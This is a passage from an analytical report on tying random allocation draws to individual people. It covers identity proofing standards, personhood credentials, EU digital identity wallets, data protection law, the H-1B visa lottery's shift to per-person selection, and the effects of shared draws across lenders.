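A national number is probably the best choice where nearly all applicants have one, but an applicant could type in someone else's. An institution that accepts several kinds of identifier needs a rule about who uses which. If a citizen can apply once with a passport and again with a national number, she gets two draws, and her chance in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The institution could require citizens to use the national number and everyone else to use a passport.

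A face is useful as an identifier because nobody can get a second one. The system can't hash a face directly, though, because two photographs of the same person produce slightly different measurements, and therefore unrelated draws. The institution has to compare the new photograph with the stored ones, find the person's record and hash the record's number.

No identifier protects against people who apply with someone else's consent. World, a company that scans people's irises to issue personhood credentials, has rewarded users with cryptocurrency for signing up. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* quotes a critic who mentions \$40 in tokens. Someone who will have an iris scanned for \$40 might lend out the credential for a similar amount. At that price, eighteen identities would be worth holding in the example. Lending an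 identity is less attractive when the approval is tied to its holder, as with a visa, or when the person whose identity was used would have to repay the loan.

### How institutions check identities

*Identity proofing* means checking that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person who claims it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the American federal standard written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into three steps. The provider collects documents and enough details to single out one person, checks that these are genuine, and then checks that the applicant is the person they describe.

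The standard sorts documents into three grades. *Fair* evidence comes from an issuer with formal identity checks, such as a bank or a mobile network. *Strong* evidence also carries a facial image or another biometric, and its issuer is under regular oversight. *Superior* evidence adds a digital signature that a computer can verify, and the issuer must have checked the holder's identity in an attended session. The standard uses these grades in defining three *identity assurance levels*.

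| Level | Where the check takes place | Evidence required | Attacks it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Online or on site, with or without staff | One piece, fair or better | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities |
| IAL2 | Online or on site, with or without staff | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Simple forgeries, stolen documents, targeted attacks |
| IAL3 | On site, with a trained agent present or on video | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample | Advanced forgery and theft |

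At every level, the provider has to collect a government identifier, such as a passport or Social Security number. The institution should hash that number together with its issuer. The provider also assigns each account its own number, preferably a random one. If the institution hashed the account number instead, a refused applicant could get a new draw by opening a second account, or by closing the old one and enrolling again. Temoshok and colleagues allow a provider to let one person hold several accounts, for instance one as a private individual and one as a company's representative. People can also close an account, after which the provider has to delete their personal information once its retention rules allow. A provider that allows several accounts must keep a record of which ones share a government identifier or the same basic details, and an institution should ask for this information.

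The standard also limits how often automated checks may fail:

| Check | Error | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Document inspection | Accepts a forged document | 10% |
| Document inspection | Rejects a genuine document | 10% |
| Comparing a face with one document | Matches two different people | 1 in 10,000 |
| Comparing a face with one document | Fails to match the right person | 1 in 100 |
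| Searching for a face among all records | Picks out the wrong person | 1 in 1,000 searches |
| Detecting masks and other fakes online | Accepts a fake | below 7% |

These rates are upper limits, and a good product may do much better. At these limits, if 10,000 honest applicants each submitted one document, inspection would reject 1,000 genuine documents, and the face comparison would then turn away 90 of the remaining 9,000 people. About 11% of honest applicants would have to try again or ask for help.

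If forged documents of a certain kind pass inspection 10% of the time and the inspections are independent, an applicant who submits ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The provider must also check the details against a reliable source such as government records, which should reveal an invented passport number.

The face comparison does little against extra identities. An impostor using a stolen passport has to look like its owner, but a person who creates several identities can put her own photograph on every forged document, so her face will match each one. To find her, the provider has to search for her face among everyone it has already enrolled, which the standard makes optional.

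Such a search needs a much more accurate program than a comparison with one document. A program that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 10,000 would find about ten false matches for each newcomer it compared with 100,000 stored faces. The standard therefore limits the errors per search. Even if only one search in 1,000 raised a false alarm, 100,000 honest applicants would produce up to 100, and the provider may not turn anyone away until a person has reviewed the match. Temoshok and colleagues give twins as an example of how such a search can go wrong.

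Some honest people cannot complete the normal process. The standard's examples include homeless people, victims of identity theft or natural disasters, people with disabilities and those without a bank account. It recommends *trusted referees*, trained staff who can accept other evidence, and *applicant references*, people who vouch for an applicant and must pass a check at the same level or higher. Both routes keep deserving applicants from being excluded, but a refused applicant could also use them to register under a new identity, so referees should search the existing records before they approve one.

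Errors may also be more common in some groups than in others. The standard allows a biometric program to perform at most 25% worse for any sex, age or skin-tone group than for the whole population. If the program fails to recognise 0.6% of all people, it may fail for no more than 0.75% of any one group.

Attackers can also use software to feed a generated video into a remote check in place of the camera's picture. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulation, but acknowledge that even live capture and tests for fakes cannot stop every attack of this kind. In-person checks are harder to fool but much less convenient for applicants who live far from an office.

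### Checking everyone or only the winners

An institution can save money by deciding first and checking only the people it is about to approve. Suppose 10,000 people apply, with an average acceptance probability of 0.2. An automated check costs \$3 and takes the applicant ten minutes. It also wrongly stops 10.9% of honest people, as it might at the NIST ceilings, and each of those cases then takes \$30 of staff time.

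| | Check everyone | Check provisional winners |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 10,000 (\$30,000) | 2,000 (\$6,000) |
| Manual reviews | 1,090 (\$32,700) | 218 (\$6,540) |
| Total cost | \$62,700 | \$12,540 |
| Applicants' time | 1,667 hours | 333 hours |
| Cost per approval | \$31 | \$6 |

Checking only winners costs a fifth as much as checking everyone, because a fifth of applicants win. The saving of \$25 per approval is small for a loan worth \$10,000 to the borrower, but would matter far more for a \$50 voucher. A lender that needs a credit record to calculate $p$ may have to check every applicant, since it can't look up the record without knowing who is applying.

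Checking only the winners is enough to make a purely invented identity useless, because nobody can collect the approval. It doesn't catch a person who gets two draws by applying with two genuine passports. If one application wins, the check finds a valid passport that belongs to her and no sign of the other application, which nobody checks because it lost.

Checking only winners also makes fraud cheaper. When the institution checks everyone, a cheat has to pay for each identity before its draw counts. When it checks only winners, he can enter a thousand passport numbers for free, see which ones win, and pay for a single forgery or accomplice. After a refusal, he will therefore keep trying as long as an identity costs less than $V$, which is \$10,000 in the example. If he had to pay in advance, a cost of \$2,000 per identity would deter him. With an acceptance probability of 0.2, checking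 only winners cuts the institution's checking costs to a fifth, but identities must be five times as expensive to deter fraud.

The institution can close much of this gap by requiring every applicant to submit a name, date of birth and photograph at the start, verifying these only for the winners, and then searching all the applications for each winner's details. A winning application with false details will fail the check, and if the details are true, the search will find other applications that share them. The woman with two passports has the same face and date of birth in both, and a cheat who uses his own photograph under a thousand names will have the same face in every application. The institution then cancels the approval or uses the draw of the earliest application.

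This works only if applicants cannot change the details later, and the institution must store photographs of 8,000 people it has refused. The search will find different people who share a name and birthday, so staff need to review the matches. If the number of places is fixed, the institution needs a reserve list to replace winners who fail the check.

### When identifiers change or records merge

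A renewed passport usually has a new number, so if the lender hashes the number, an applicant can legally get a new draw by renewing. Suppose renewal costs \$130. For an applicant the lender has just refused at an acceptance probability of 0.2, the new draw is worth \$2,000.

The institution can require everyone to use the same passport throughout a round, as the American H-1B visa selection does. In longer rounds, some passports will expire or get lost, so a more general solution is a register that gives each person an internal number and links all known identifiers to it. The system then hashes the internal number, and a renewed passport gives the same draw as the old one. To link the two passports, the institution can ask for the previous passport number whenever a passport was issued after the round began. If the applicant claims never to have had an earlier passport, it can compare their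 name, date of birth and place of birth with those on file.

With the register, the institution can no longer delete all its files and still compute the same draws, because only the register links old passports to new ones. The institution can at least store keyed hashes of the identifiers instead of the identifiers themselves, using a different key from the one that produces the draws.

Institutions should not include names in the hash if there is any alternative. People change their names when they marry or divorce, and different officials may write the same Arabic or Russian name in several ways in Latin letters. If an applicant has no identity number, an institution may have to use the name at birth with the date and place of birth. Temoshok and colleagues let trusted referees resolve mismatches by looking at evidence of a recent name change. For a fixed draw, the referee should add the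 new name to the existing record and keep the draw unchanged.

The opposite error is to merge two people into one record. Sharing only a draw is harmless, but if they share a record, the system may treat the second person's application as a repeat and return the first person's saved score, or refuse it because the first person already has a loan.

Correcting records also creates an opportunity to re-roll. If anyone who complained about a merged record received a new random draw, refused applicants would start to claim they had been confused with a stranger. It is safer to compute the separated person's draw from that person's own verified identifier, so that officials have no choice over the result. When the institution discovers that two records belong to one person, it should keep the older record's draw. Keeping the better draw would give an applicant with a $p$ of 0.3 a chance of 0.51,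 rewarding her for having a duplicate.

### A stable code that does not reveal a name

The system needs to recognise a returning applicant, but not necessarily to know who she is. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on credentials that make this possible. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements for them. The issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the credential produces a different pseudonym for each service, so that neither the issuer nor the services can trace a person's activity, even if they cooperate.

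One way to build such a credential starts with a secret number $s$ on the holder's phone. The issuer checks that the person has no credential yet and certifies the secret without seeing it. When the holder visits a service, the phone computes

$$\text{code} = F_s(\text{name of the service}),$$

where $F$ is a pseudorandom function with $s$ as its key. The same person gets the same code at a given service every time, while codes at different services look unrelated. The phone also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the service that the code comes from a certified secret but reveals nothing else about it.

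The institution can use this code instead of the passport number and compute the draw with its own key. The holder can see the code but not the institution's key, so she can't predict the draw. Other institutions receive different codes and can't tell from them that she has applied elsewhere.

Adler and colleagues argue that such credentials can withstand advanced AI because an AI system cannot appear in person or break modern cryptography. However, they envisage several competing issuers, such as governments and private organisations. This is a disadvantage for a fixed draw, because a person with credentials from three issuers has three codes and therefore three draws. If each draw has an acceptance probability of 0.2, her chance of being accepted at least once is 0.49. An institution should accept credentials from only one issuer, or from issuers that check one another's lists.

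Lost phones are a harder problem. If the holder alone knows the secret and loses it, the issuer has to certify a new one, which gives her a new code and a new draw. A refused applicant would then have an incentive to report her phone lost. If the issuer keeps a copy of the secret, it can restore the old code, but it can also compute her code at any service and track her across services. An encrypted backup held by the user prevents this tracking, but nobody can force her to use it.

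In many decisions, applicants cannot be anonymous. A bank has to know its borrowers, and a visa names its holder. Personhood credentials make more sense where the merits of an application do not depend on who submits it, as in an anonymous competition for small grants.

### Identity wallets and personhood credentials in 2026

The European Union is building the largest system that might supply such identifiers. According to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), each member state must offer its citizens at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and certain private companies must accept the wallets a year later. A wallet is a phone app that holds official documents and can disclose a single fact, such as that the user is over 18. Wallets must meet the EU's "high" level of assurance, which requires issuers to check identities thoroughly.

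Most EU countries look likely to miss the deadline for launching digital identity wallets. Two months before it, only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch in time, according to El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026). Six more had a test version, 17 said they were working on it, and Bulgaria said it would be late. A month earlier, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* named Italy, France and Finland as furthest along and reported that Sweden does not expect a wallet before 2028. In November, no national wallet was listed as certified, and an expert quoted in Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* thought full certification could take until late 2027. Companies not registered in the EU cannot sign up to receive data from the wallets.

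A fixed draw requires limiting each person to one pseudonym per service, so the wallets' pseudonyms are unlikely to help. The EU's technical framework bases them on WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, which normally creates a new random key at each registration and doesn't impose that limit. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) suggests, as a secondary goal, adding *rate-limited* pseudonyms, which would cap the number of accounts a person can create.

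Germany plans to launch its EUDI Wallet on 2 January 2027 without pseudonymous logins, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. A study for the German consumer federation found that services that receive signed data from the wallet could link a user's activity by pooling that data. An institution could still use verified identity data from a wallet to look up an applicant in its register. However, Legal 500 stresses that using a wallet is voluntary and that people who decline must not be disadvantaged. The institution must therefore offer another way to apply, and both ways must lead to the same identifier for a given applicant.

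World is the best-known private issuer. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs the iris, and the company said in April 2026 that 18 million people had used it. That is about 0.2% of the world's population. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* later put sign-ups at 450 million, which is hard to reconcile with the number of scans. Regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and elsewhere have banned the company or taken action against it. It has nevertheless moved into business services. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reported that the company launched tools for banks in October 2026.

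Privacy can also conflict with fixed draws, as in World's latest design. According to MPost's *Introducing The New World ID*, the upgraded credential uses one-time codes so that nobody can link separate interactions. A fixed draw requires the institution to link a second application to the first. One-time codes would be enough for a round that accepts a single application from each person, but a lender that allows people to reapply would need a code that stays the same across applications.

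### Hashed identifiers and data protection law

An institution that replaces passport numbers with keyed hashes is still subject to data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is *pseudonymised* if linking it to a person requires additional information that the holder keeps separately. It is still personal data for anyone who can make that link by means they are reasonably likely to use. An institution with the key can hash any passport number and look for the result in its files, so the hashes, and the draws and decisions stored with them, are personal data for that institution.

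The GDPR might not cover a researcher who receives only keyed hashes and decisions, without the key, unless other details in the file, such as a birthday and a postcode, reveal who people are. In September 2025, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has a realistic way to identify the people concerned. This argument would hardly work for passport numbers hashed without a key, because anyone can reverse those hashes.

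Keyed hashing is still worthwhile as a security measure. A thief who steals the register but not the key cannot read the passport numbers or search for a particular person. But the institution must still justify collecting the identifier, decide how long to keep it, and answer requests from applicants. Using face or iris scans requires a stronger justification, since the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

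AEPD's *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)* argues for safeguards that stop services using the EU wallets from asking users to identify themselves unless strictly necessary. A lender can easily meet that test. The organiser of a lottery for free concert tickets might have to explain why pseudonyms are not enough, and could answer that the available ones do not stop people from entering twice.

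Applicants' right to see their own data may cover the draw, since it is a number about an identified person, but no court appears to have settled this. An applicant who knew her draw could tell how strong her case must be before it is worth reapplying. This does no harm if she has only one identifier, but if she has two that the institution has not linked, she could request both draws and apply with the better one.

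## The US H-1B visa lottery: from one entry per registration to one per person

The American H-1B visa lottery is probably the largest measured example of tying chance to a person. The visa lets employers hire foreign workers for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a particular field. Employers ask for far more of these visas than the law allows, so U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), holds a lottery. A computer selects at random, without using a keyed hash. But since March 2024 the lottery, like a fixed draw, has given a worker no extra chances when several employers apply for the same person.

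### How the selection changed

Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus up to 20,000 who have a master's degree or higher from an American university. Since 2020, employers have first submitted a short electronic registration for each worker they want to hire. If USCIS selects the registration, the employer may file the full application, called a petition, which an official then approves or denies. If too few employers file petitions, USCIS selects again from that year's remaining registrations.

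The US fiscal year starts in October and registration is the March before, so the lottery for fiscal 2025 took place in March 2024. Years in the rest of this section are fiscal years.

Until 2024, every registration was a separate entry. An employer could register a worker only once, but any number of employers could register the same worker. In the final rule that changed the selection, DHS (2024) mentions a case of more than 80 registrations for one person. USCIS suspected that some companies were working together to improve a worker's chances.

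Since 2025, USCIS has selected workers instead of registrations. When it selects a worker, every employer that registered that person gets a notice and may file a petition.

A ban on multiple registrations would have been simpler, but a federal court had reasoned in 2022 that it would conflict with immigration law. Under that law, a worker with several approved petitions counts only once towards the limit, so the law must allow several employers to petition for the same worker. DHS therefore let any number of employers register the same worker but removed the advantage of having more than one.

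One commenter argued that workers were entitled to the extra chances because the law requires visas to be issued in the order employers file petitions, so a worker with several petitions should have several chances to be among the earliest. DHS replied that a registration is not a petition and that the law does not specify how to handle petitions that arrive at the same time.

Filing several petitions for one worker can still help under the new selection, because officials examine each petition separately and each is another chance of approval. DHS therefore kept an older ban on related companies filing more than one petition for the same worker without a legitimate business need.

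### What several registrations were worth

The table shows figures from USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process*, with the share of eligible registrations that were for workers who had more than one eligible registration. Eligible registrations exclude duplicates from the same employer, registrations that employers deleted, and those with invalid passport details or failed payments.

| Fiscal year | Total | Eligible | For workers with one | For workers with several | Share for workers with several | Selected |
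|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 274,237 | 269,424 | 241,299 | 28,125 | 10% | 124,415 |
| 2022 | 308,613 | 301,447 | 211,304 | 90,143 | 30% | 131,924 |
| 2023 | 483,927 | 474,421 | 309,241 | 165,180 | 35% | 127,600 |
| 2024 | 780,884 | 758,994 | 350,103 | 408,891 | 54% | 188,400 |
| 2025 | 479,953 | 470,342 | 423,028 | 47,314 | 10% | 135,137 |
| 2026 | 358,737 | 343,981 | 336,153 | 7,828 | 2% | 120,141 |

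In 2024, USCIS selected 188,400 of 758,994 eligible registrations, or 24.8%. If each registration had that chance independently of the others, a worker with five registrations was selected at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.248)^5 \approx 0.76,$$

compared with 0.25 for a worker with one. The registration fee was \$10, so four extra registrations cost \$40. With 80 registrations, selection would have been practically certain.

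This is an approximation. The selections were not quite independent, because USCIS selected a fixed number of registrations, but that hardly matters in such a large pool. A bigger problem is that 24.8% is an average over workers with different chances. Workers with an American master's degree entered a second selection, for 20,000 extra places, if they missed out in the main one, so their chance per registration was higher than 24.8% and other workers' was lower. Selection only allowed an employer to file a petition, which USCIS could still refuse.

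The extra registrations hurt workers who had only one. The share of registrations selected fell from 46% in 2021 to 25% in 2024, then rose to 29% in 2025 and 35% in 2026. The share rose only four percentage points in 2025, although the number of registrations fell by more than a third, because USCIS selected about 1.6 registrations for each available place, down from 2.2 in 2024. Many of the 2024 selections went unused because a worker selected three times could use only one visa.

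### Separating the causes of the fall

The clearest comparison is between 2024 and 2025, because the fee was \$10 in both years and salaries did not yet affect a worker's chances. Registrations for workers with more than one fell by 88%, while registrations for workers with only one rose by 21%. A general fall in demand for visas would probably have reduced both numbers. The rise may include many workers who would have had several registrations under the old selection process.

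USCIS was also investigating fraud when the selection changed. Using evidence from the 2023 and 2024 lotteries, it refused or revoked petitions and referred cases for prosecution. This would have deterred the same registrations as the new selection did, so the totals cannot show how much each contributed. USCIS attributes the fall "in large part" to the new selection but also credits the investigations. The agency has an interest in reporting success, but its explanation is plausible because the new selection makes an extra registration under the same passport useless for winning the lottery, whereas an investigation only makes cheating riskier.

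The fall was much larger than DHS had forecast. DHS expected about 73,500 fewer registrations a year, based on 2021 to 2023, when employers submitted an average of 355,592 registrations a year for 282,091 workers. Between 2024 and 2025, registrations for workers who had more than one fell by 361,577, mainly because there had been far more of them in 2024 than in the years DHS averaged.

The figures may miss some remaining abuse. USCIS now relies mainly on passports to tell workers apart, so if someone registers under two passports and USCIS does not notice, the table counts that person as two workers with one registration each. Some people may have done this in response to the new selection. In January 2026 USCIS was still reviewing the 2025 data for attempts to cheat.

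The further fall in 2026 is harder to interpret because the fee rose from \$10 to \$215. Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data* argues that the higher fee encouraged employers to register only workers they were committed to hiring. Consistent with this, the number of workers with a single registration fell by 21%, even though the number of participating employers rose from about 52,700 to 57,600. The fee probably also explains some of the fall in multiple registrations, from 47,314 to 7,828. In 2026, only about 3,000 of 339,000 workers had more than one registration.

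USCIS published its first figures for fiscal year 2027 in May 2026. Mint's *H-1B visa registrations see 38% drop; Green Card petitions next?* reports that employers properly submitted 211,600 registrations, 38.5% fewer than the year before. Of the workers selected, 71.5% had an American master's degree or higher, up from 57%. Only 17.7% of selected registrations were for jobs at the lowest of four wage levels.

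Selecting by person can explain very little of this fall. Even if all 7,828 registrations for workers who had more than one had disappeared, that would account for only 6% of the drop. Two other policies had changed since the previous lottery. One was the introduction of *wage-weighted selection*, first used in the March 2026 lottery. National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026) explains that a worker now has one to four entries, depending on the wage level of the job, so this is a weighted draw of the kind described earlier.

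The other change was a \$100,000 payment for certain petitions filed from 21 September 2025. According to National Law Review's *H-1B FY2027 Cap Reached* (2026), employers owe it when USCIS cannot approve the petition as a change of status for someone already in the country, unless the government grants an exception. It therefore mainly affects employers hiring from abroad.

Registrations by the largest IT staffing and outsourcing firms fell 92%, from 24,946 to 2,055. EconoTimes' *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (2026) notes that the published figures do not separate the effects of the two policies. A lawyer quoted in Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* attributed part of the fall to companies' growing use of AI.

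Comparisons with later years may also be difficult. In September 2026 President Trump extended the restriction behind the \$100,000 payment for another year, but a legal challenge had temporarily blocked the payment by mid-October. In August, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) had proposed a separate fee of \$103,265 for every petition that follows a successful registration.

### Which document stands for a person

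To give each worker one entry, USCIS has to recognise when two employers have registered the same person. Each registration must include the number, issuing country and expiry date of a valid passport or travel document. A worker may use only one such document, which must be the one they intend to use to enter the United States. USCIS rejects placeholders such as "NA" or "00000" in place of the document number.

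DHS originally proposed to accept only passports. Commenters objected that this would exclude stateless people, refugees and others whose governments would not issue or renew a passport. DHS agreed and decided to also accept other travel documents valid for entry to the United States. It did not expect this to give many people a second identity, because hardly anyone would have a legitimate reason to use both a passport and another travel document for the same journey.

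Some commenters suggested adding American work permit cards, or identity documents from national, state and local governments, to the list. DHS refused because each additional type of document would give more people a second way to register. A worker can have several work permit numbers, or a work permit and a passport. Driving licences and consular identity cards also vary in reliability, and nobody can use them to enter the country on an H-1B visa.

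DHS also rejected a suggestion to let people register without a passport if they could get one before the petition. It argued that workers would need a passport or travel document to enter the country anyway, and that the requirement only meant getting it earlier. A worker whose government takes months to issue a passport could still miss a year's lottery.

Other commenters thought that a passport number was too weak an identifier, because people can forge passports or hold two genuine ones. They proposed several stronger checks:

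- *A Social Security or taxpayer number.* DHS replied that people who had never worked in the United States would probably not have one.
- *Photographs or other biometrics.* DHS considered it impractical to collect these from everyone before registration, especially from workers abroad.
- *A list of previous passports.* DHS thought this would be too much work for workers, employers and officials.
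- *A personal number issued by USCIS before registration.* DHS saw no benefit, because it would still have to rely on the worker for the underlying information.

Refusing to collect a passport history is easier to defend here than for a lender that accepts applications all year. A worker who renews a passport after registration closes cannot use the new number to enter the same lottery again. The main risk is that one employer registers the worker under the old passport and another under the new one, but registration usually lasts only about two weeks.

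Dual nationals are a greater risk because they can have two valid passports. DHS allows them to register under only one. USCIS also collects each worker's name, date of birth and country of birth, and uses these to look for people registered under more than one document. If it finds such a person, it may invalidate the registrations and deny or revoke any petition based on them, even if both passports are genuine.

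This penalty can deter people even if USCIS misses many cases. In 2026, USCIS selected 118,660 of about 339,000 workers, a chance of 0.35. A dual national who entered twice would have had a chance of about 0.58 if the two entries were independent. If USCIS detected the double entry with probability $d$ and then cancelled both entries, the chance of success would be $0.58(1-d)$, which is below 0.35 when $d$ is above about 0.4. Possible prosecution makes cheating even less attractive.

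### When the details do not match

An employer's petition must contain the same identifying details as its registration, with evidence of the passport or travel document used at registration. Financial Express' *H-1B selection process for 2027 season complete* (2026) lists this among the requirements that still applied in 2026, after the change to weighted selection.

A worker's details can change for good reasons between registration in March and the petition, so DHS lets officials accept a new name after marriage, a change in gender identity, or a new passport number after a renewal or theft. If the passport has expired, the employer enters the new passport's details on the petition, sends evidence of both passports and explains the change. USCIS also accepts passports past their printed expiry date if the issuing government has extended their validity, as Venezuela has done.

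When USCIS finds a mismatch, an official decides whether to reject the petition, normally after telling the employer about the problem and letting it explain. This takes more work than automatic rejection, which would shut out people who had merely renewed a passport.

A typing error may give the same worker two entries, for example if one employer enters a passport number correctly and another gets a digit wrong. Commenters asked DHS to add an exception for innocent errors to the regulation. DHS refused because employers might then make such errors deliberately and claim they were accidents. Officials can still excuse a genuine mistake, but employers cannot count on it. DHS also declined to limit the revocation of approved petitions to intentional errors, partly because officials would have to establish the employer's intent.

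USCIS is stricter when one employer registers the same worker twice. The employer can delete the extra registration until the deadline. After that, USCIS removes all of that employer's registrations for the worker, with no refund and no appeal. Registrations from other employers remain valid. USCIS lists entering a worker more than once as one of the two most common mistakes, so the penalty probably falls on many careless employers and on workers who did nothing wrong. Counting the duplicates as one, as USCIS already does when they come from different employers, would be gentler.

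DHS was also asked to give employers time to correct a failed payment after selection. It refused because employers could then register many workers, see which ones won, and pay only for those. Checking identities only after the decision creates the same problem.

### People with several genuine offers

A worker with two genuine job offers loses an advantage under the new selection. By the same approximation, two registrations gave a 0.43 chance of selection in 2024, compared with about 0.29 for any worker in 2025. In 2021, when multiple registrations were much less common, two offers gave a chance of 0.71 and one gave 0.46. One commenter argued that highly qualified people should have better chances and that USCIS should pursue fraudulent companies instead of taking chances away from workers with several offers.

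DHS accepted that some of these workers might lose out, but thought it more important to give everyone the same chance. It replied that under the old selection, registrations without a serious job behind them were already crowding out people with two or three real offers. It also questioned whether the number of offers is a good measure of talent. Some companies or industries have ethics rules against accepting more than one offer at a time, so an excellent candidate may have only one registration. DHS added that exceptional workers may qualify for another visa or find an employer exempt from the H-1B limit.

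Having several offers still helps a worker after selection, because every employer that registered the worker can file a petition. The worker can choose between them and may still get a visa if one petition fails. Some employers wanted USCIS to tell them, before they spent money on a petition, whether the worker had other registrations. DHS declined and said it expected employers to ask the worker.

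The government can give stronger candidates better chances without counting their employers. Wage-weighted selection does this by using the offered wage as a measure of skill. A worker at the highest wage level gets four entries, whether one company or five wants to hire them. Employers now have a reason to overstate the wage level instead of finding another company to submit a registration, and USCIS requires them to support the level with evidence when they file the petition.

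## How widely and how long one draw should count

The system hashes each applicant's identifier together with a context label. The label determines which decisions a draw covers. For a car loan, a bank might put the label "Harbour Bank, car loans, 2026" in front of the applicant's passport number. The applicant then has one draw for all car loan applications to that bank in 2026, and independent draws for 2027, for mortgages and for every other bank.

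The designer can widen the scope of a draw by leaving fields out of the hash input. Omitting the year gives an applicant the same draw for life, and omitting the programme applies one draw to everything the bank offers.

The institution has to assign the labels itself. Suppose car loans and personal loans have different labels, and either would pay for a car. An applicant with a 0.2 chance of approval for each can apply for both and has a 0.36 chance of getting at least one. Programmes that meet the same need should therefore share a label.

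Institutions with different secret keys get independent draws, whatever their labels contain. To share a draw, they would need a common key or a central service that computes draws for all of them. They could also share one by accident if they all buy software from a vendor that uses one key for every customer and leaves the customer's name out of the label.

### One draw at ten lenders

Suppose ten lenders each give an applicant an acceptance probability of 0.2. If they share one draw, all ten accept her when it is below 0.2 and refuse her otherwise. With separate draws, the chance that all ten refuse her is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

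| Acceptance probability at each lender | Refused by all ten with a shared draw | Refused by all ten with separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |

Each lender approves the same share of applicants whether or not the lenders share a draw. If ten lenders each approve 20% of applicants, people receive two offers on average either way, but with a shared draw a fifth of them get ten offers and the rest get none.

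Separate lenders can use separate draws because they risk their own money and make their own decisions. This lets an applicant shop around, which resembles the repetition that a fixed draw is meant to stop, but ten lenders with human loan officers would also have given her ten chances. The branches of a single benefits agency apply the same rules to the same budget, so they should share a label that gives each applicant the same draw at every branch. Otherwise, refused applicants will travel from one branch to the next.

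The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have made the main argument against shared luck, though they were writing about flawed algorithms rather than draws. In their view, a lender does not usually wrong someone just by refusing her for an arbitrary reason, because borrowers have no general right to a lender that chooses its customers well. The moral problem arises when many lenders use the same tool, or tools trained on similar data, so that a person misjudged by one lender can't find another that will accept her. Shutting someone out of most credit or employment requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

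A shared draw would be an extreme case of this, since it has nothing to do with whether the applicant would repay. The argument is weaker for minor goods and for a draw that only a few institutions share.

Creel and Hellman suggest that institutions keep several models of about equal quality and pick one at random for each decision. If a lender picked again for every application, a refused applicant could keep applying until she got a favourable model. The lender could instead pick the model using a keyed hash of her identifier and the lender's label. She would then always get the same model at that lender but might get a different one at another.

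Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, measured how much lotteries reduce the *systemic exclusion rate*, the share of people whom every decision-maker refuses. In one simulation, each decision-maker had places for a quarter of the candidates. It gave half its places to the strongest candidates and filled the rest by weighted lottery among those ranked next. Compared with taking the top quarter, this lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2% and, with more than two decision-makers, cut the systemic exclusion rate by over 20%.

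They also used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland to simulate a programme for those likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. When all the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% went to people who did stay unemployed that long. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this share by less than one percentage point, because the predictions hardly distinguish between those people.

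Fixed draws reduce exclusion only if each decision-maker holds its own lottery. If decision-makers shared each candidate's draw and scored candidates similarly, nearly the same people would win everywhere, and most of the benefit would disappear. This is a real possibility in hiring, where over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use tools from a single vendor, HireVue, according to Jain and colleagues. If such a vendor added fixed draws to its product, it would need to include the employer's name in the label.

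### When the models agree

Separate draws do little for people whose acceptance probability is low everywhere. If it is 0.05 at each of the ten lenders, 60% of these applicants still get no loan. That is reasonable if 0.05 is the right figure. But if an applicant deserves 0.5 and every lender's model mistakenly assigns her 0.05, her chance of getting at least one loan falls from 0.999 to 0.40, even with separate draws.

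Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would have matched a third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. These models are now old, but agreement rose with accuracy, so newer ones may well share even more of their errors.

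The researchers also had 20 models score 60 résumés against job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had picked its quarter at random, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. The 20% probably includes some applicants who were unsuitable for the job and so were not unfairly excluded.

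A fixed draw can't correct a shared error in the acceptance probability. Lenders that want to reduce such errors need models that differ in what they get wrong, and buying from different suppliers is only a partial solution.

### Where places are limited

A school with 100 places has to refuse one child to admit another, whereas a lender can approve one more person without refusing anyone else. But a child who wins places at five schools can take only one, and the other four places go to other children, so shared luck excludes fewer people than the table of lenders suggests.

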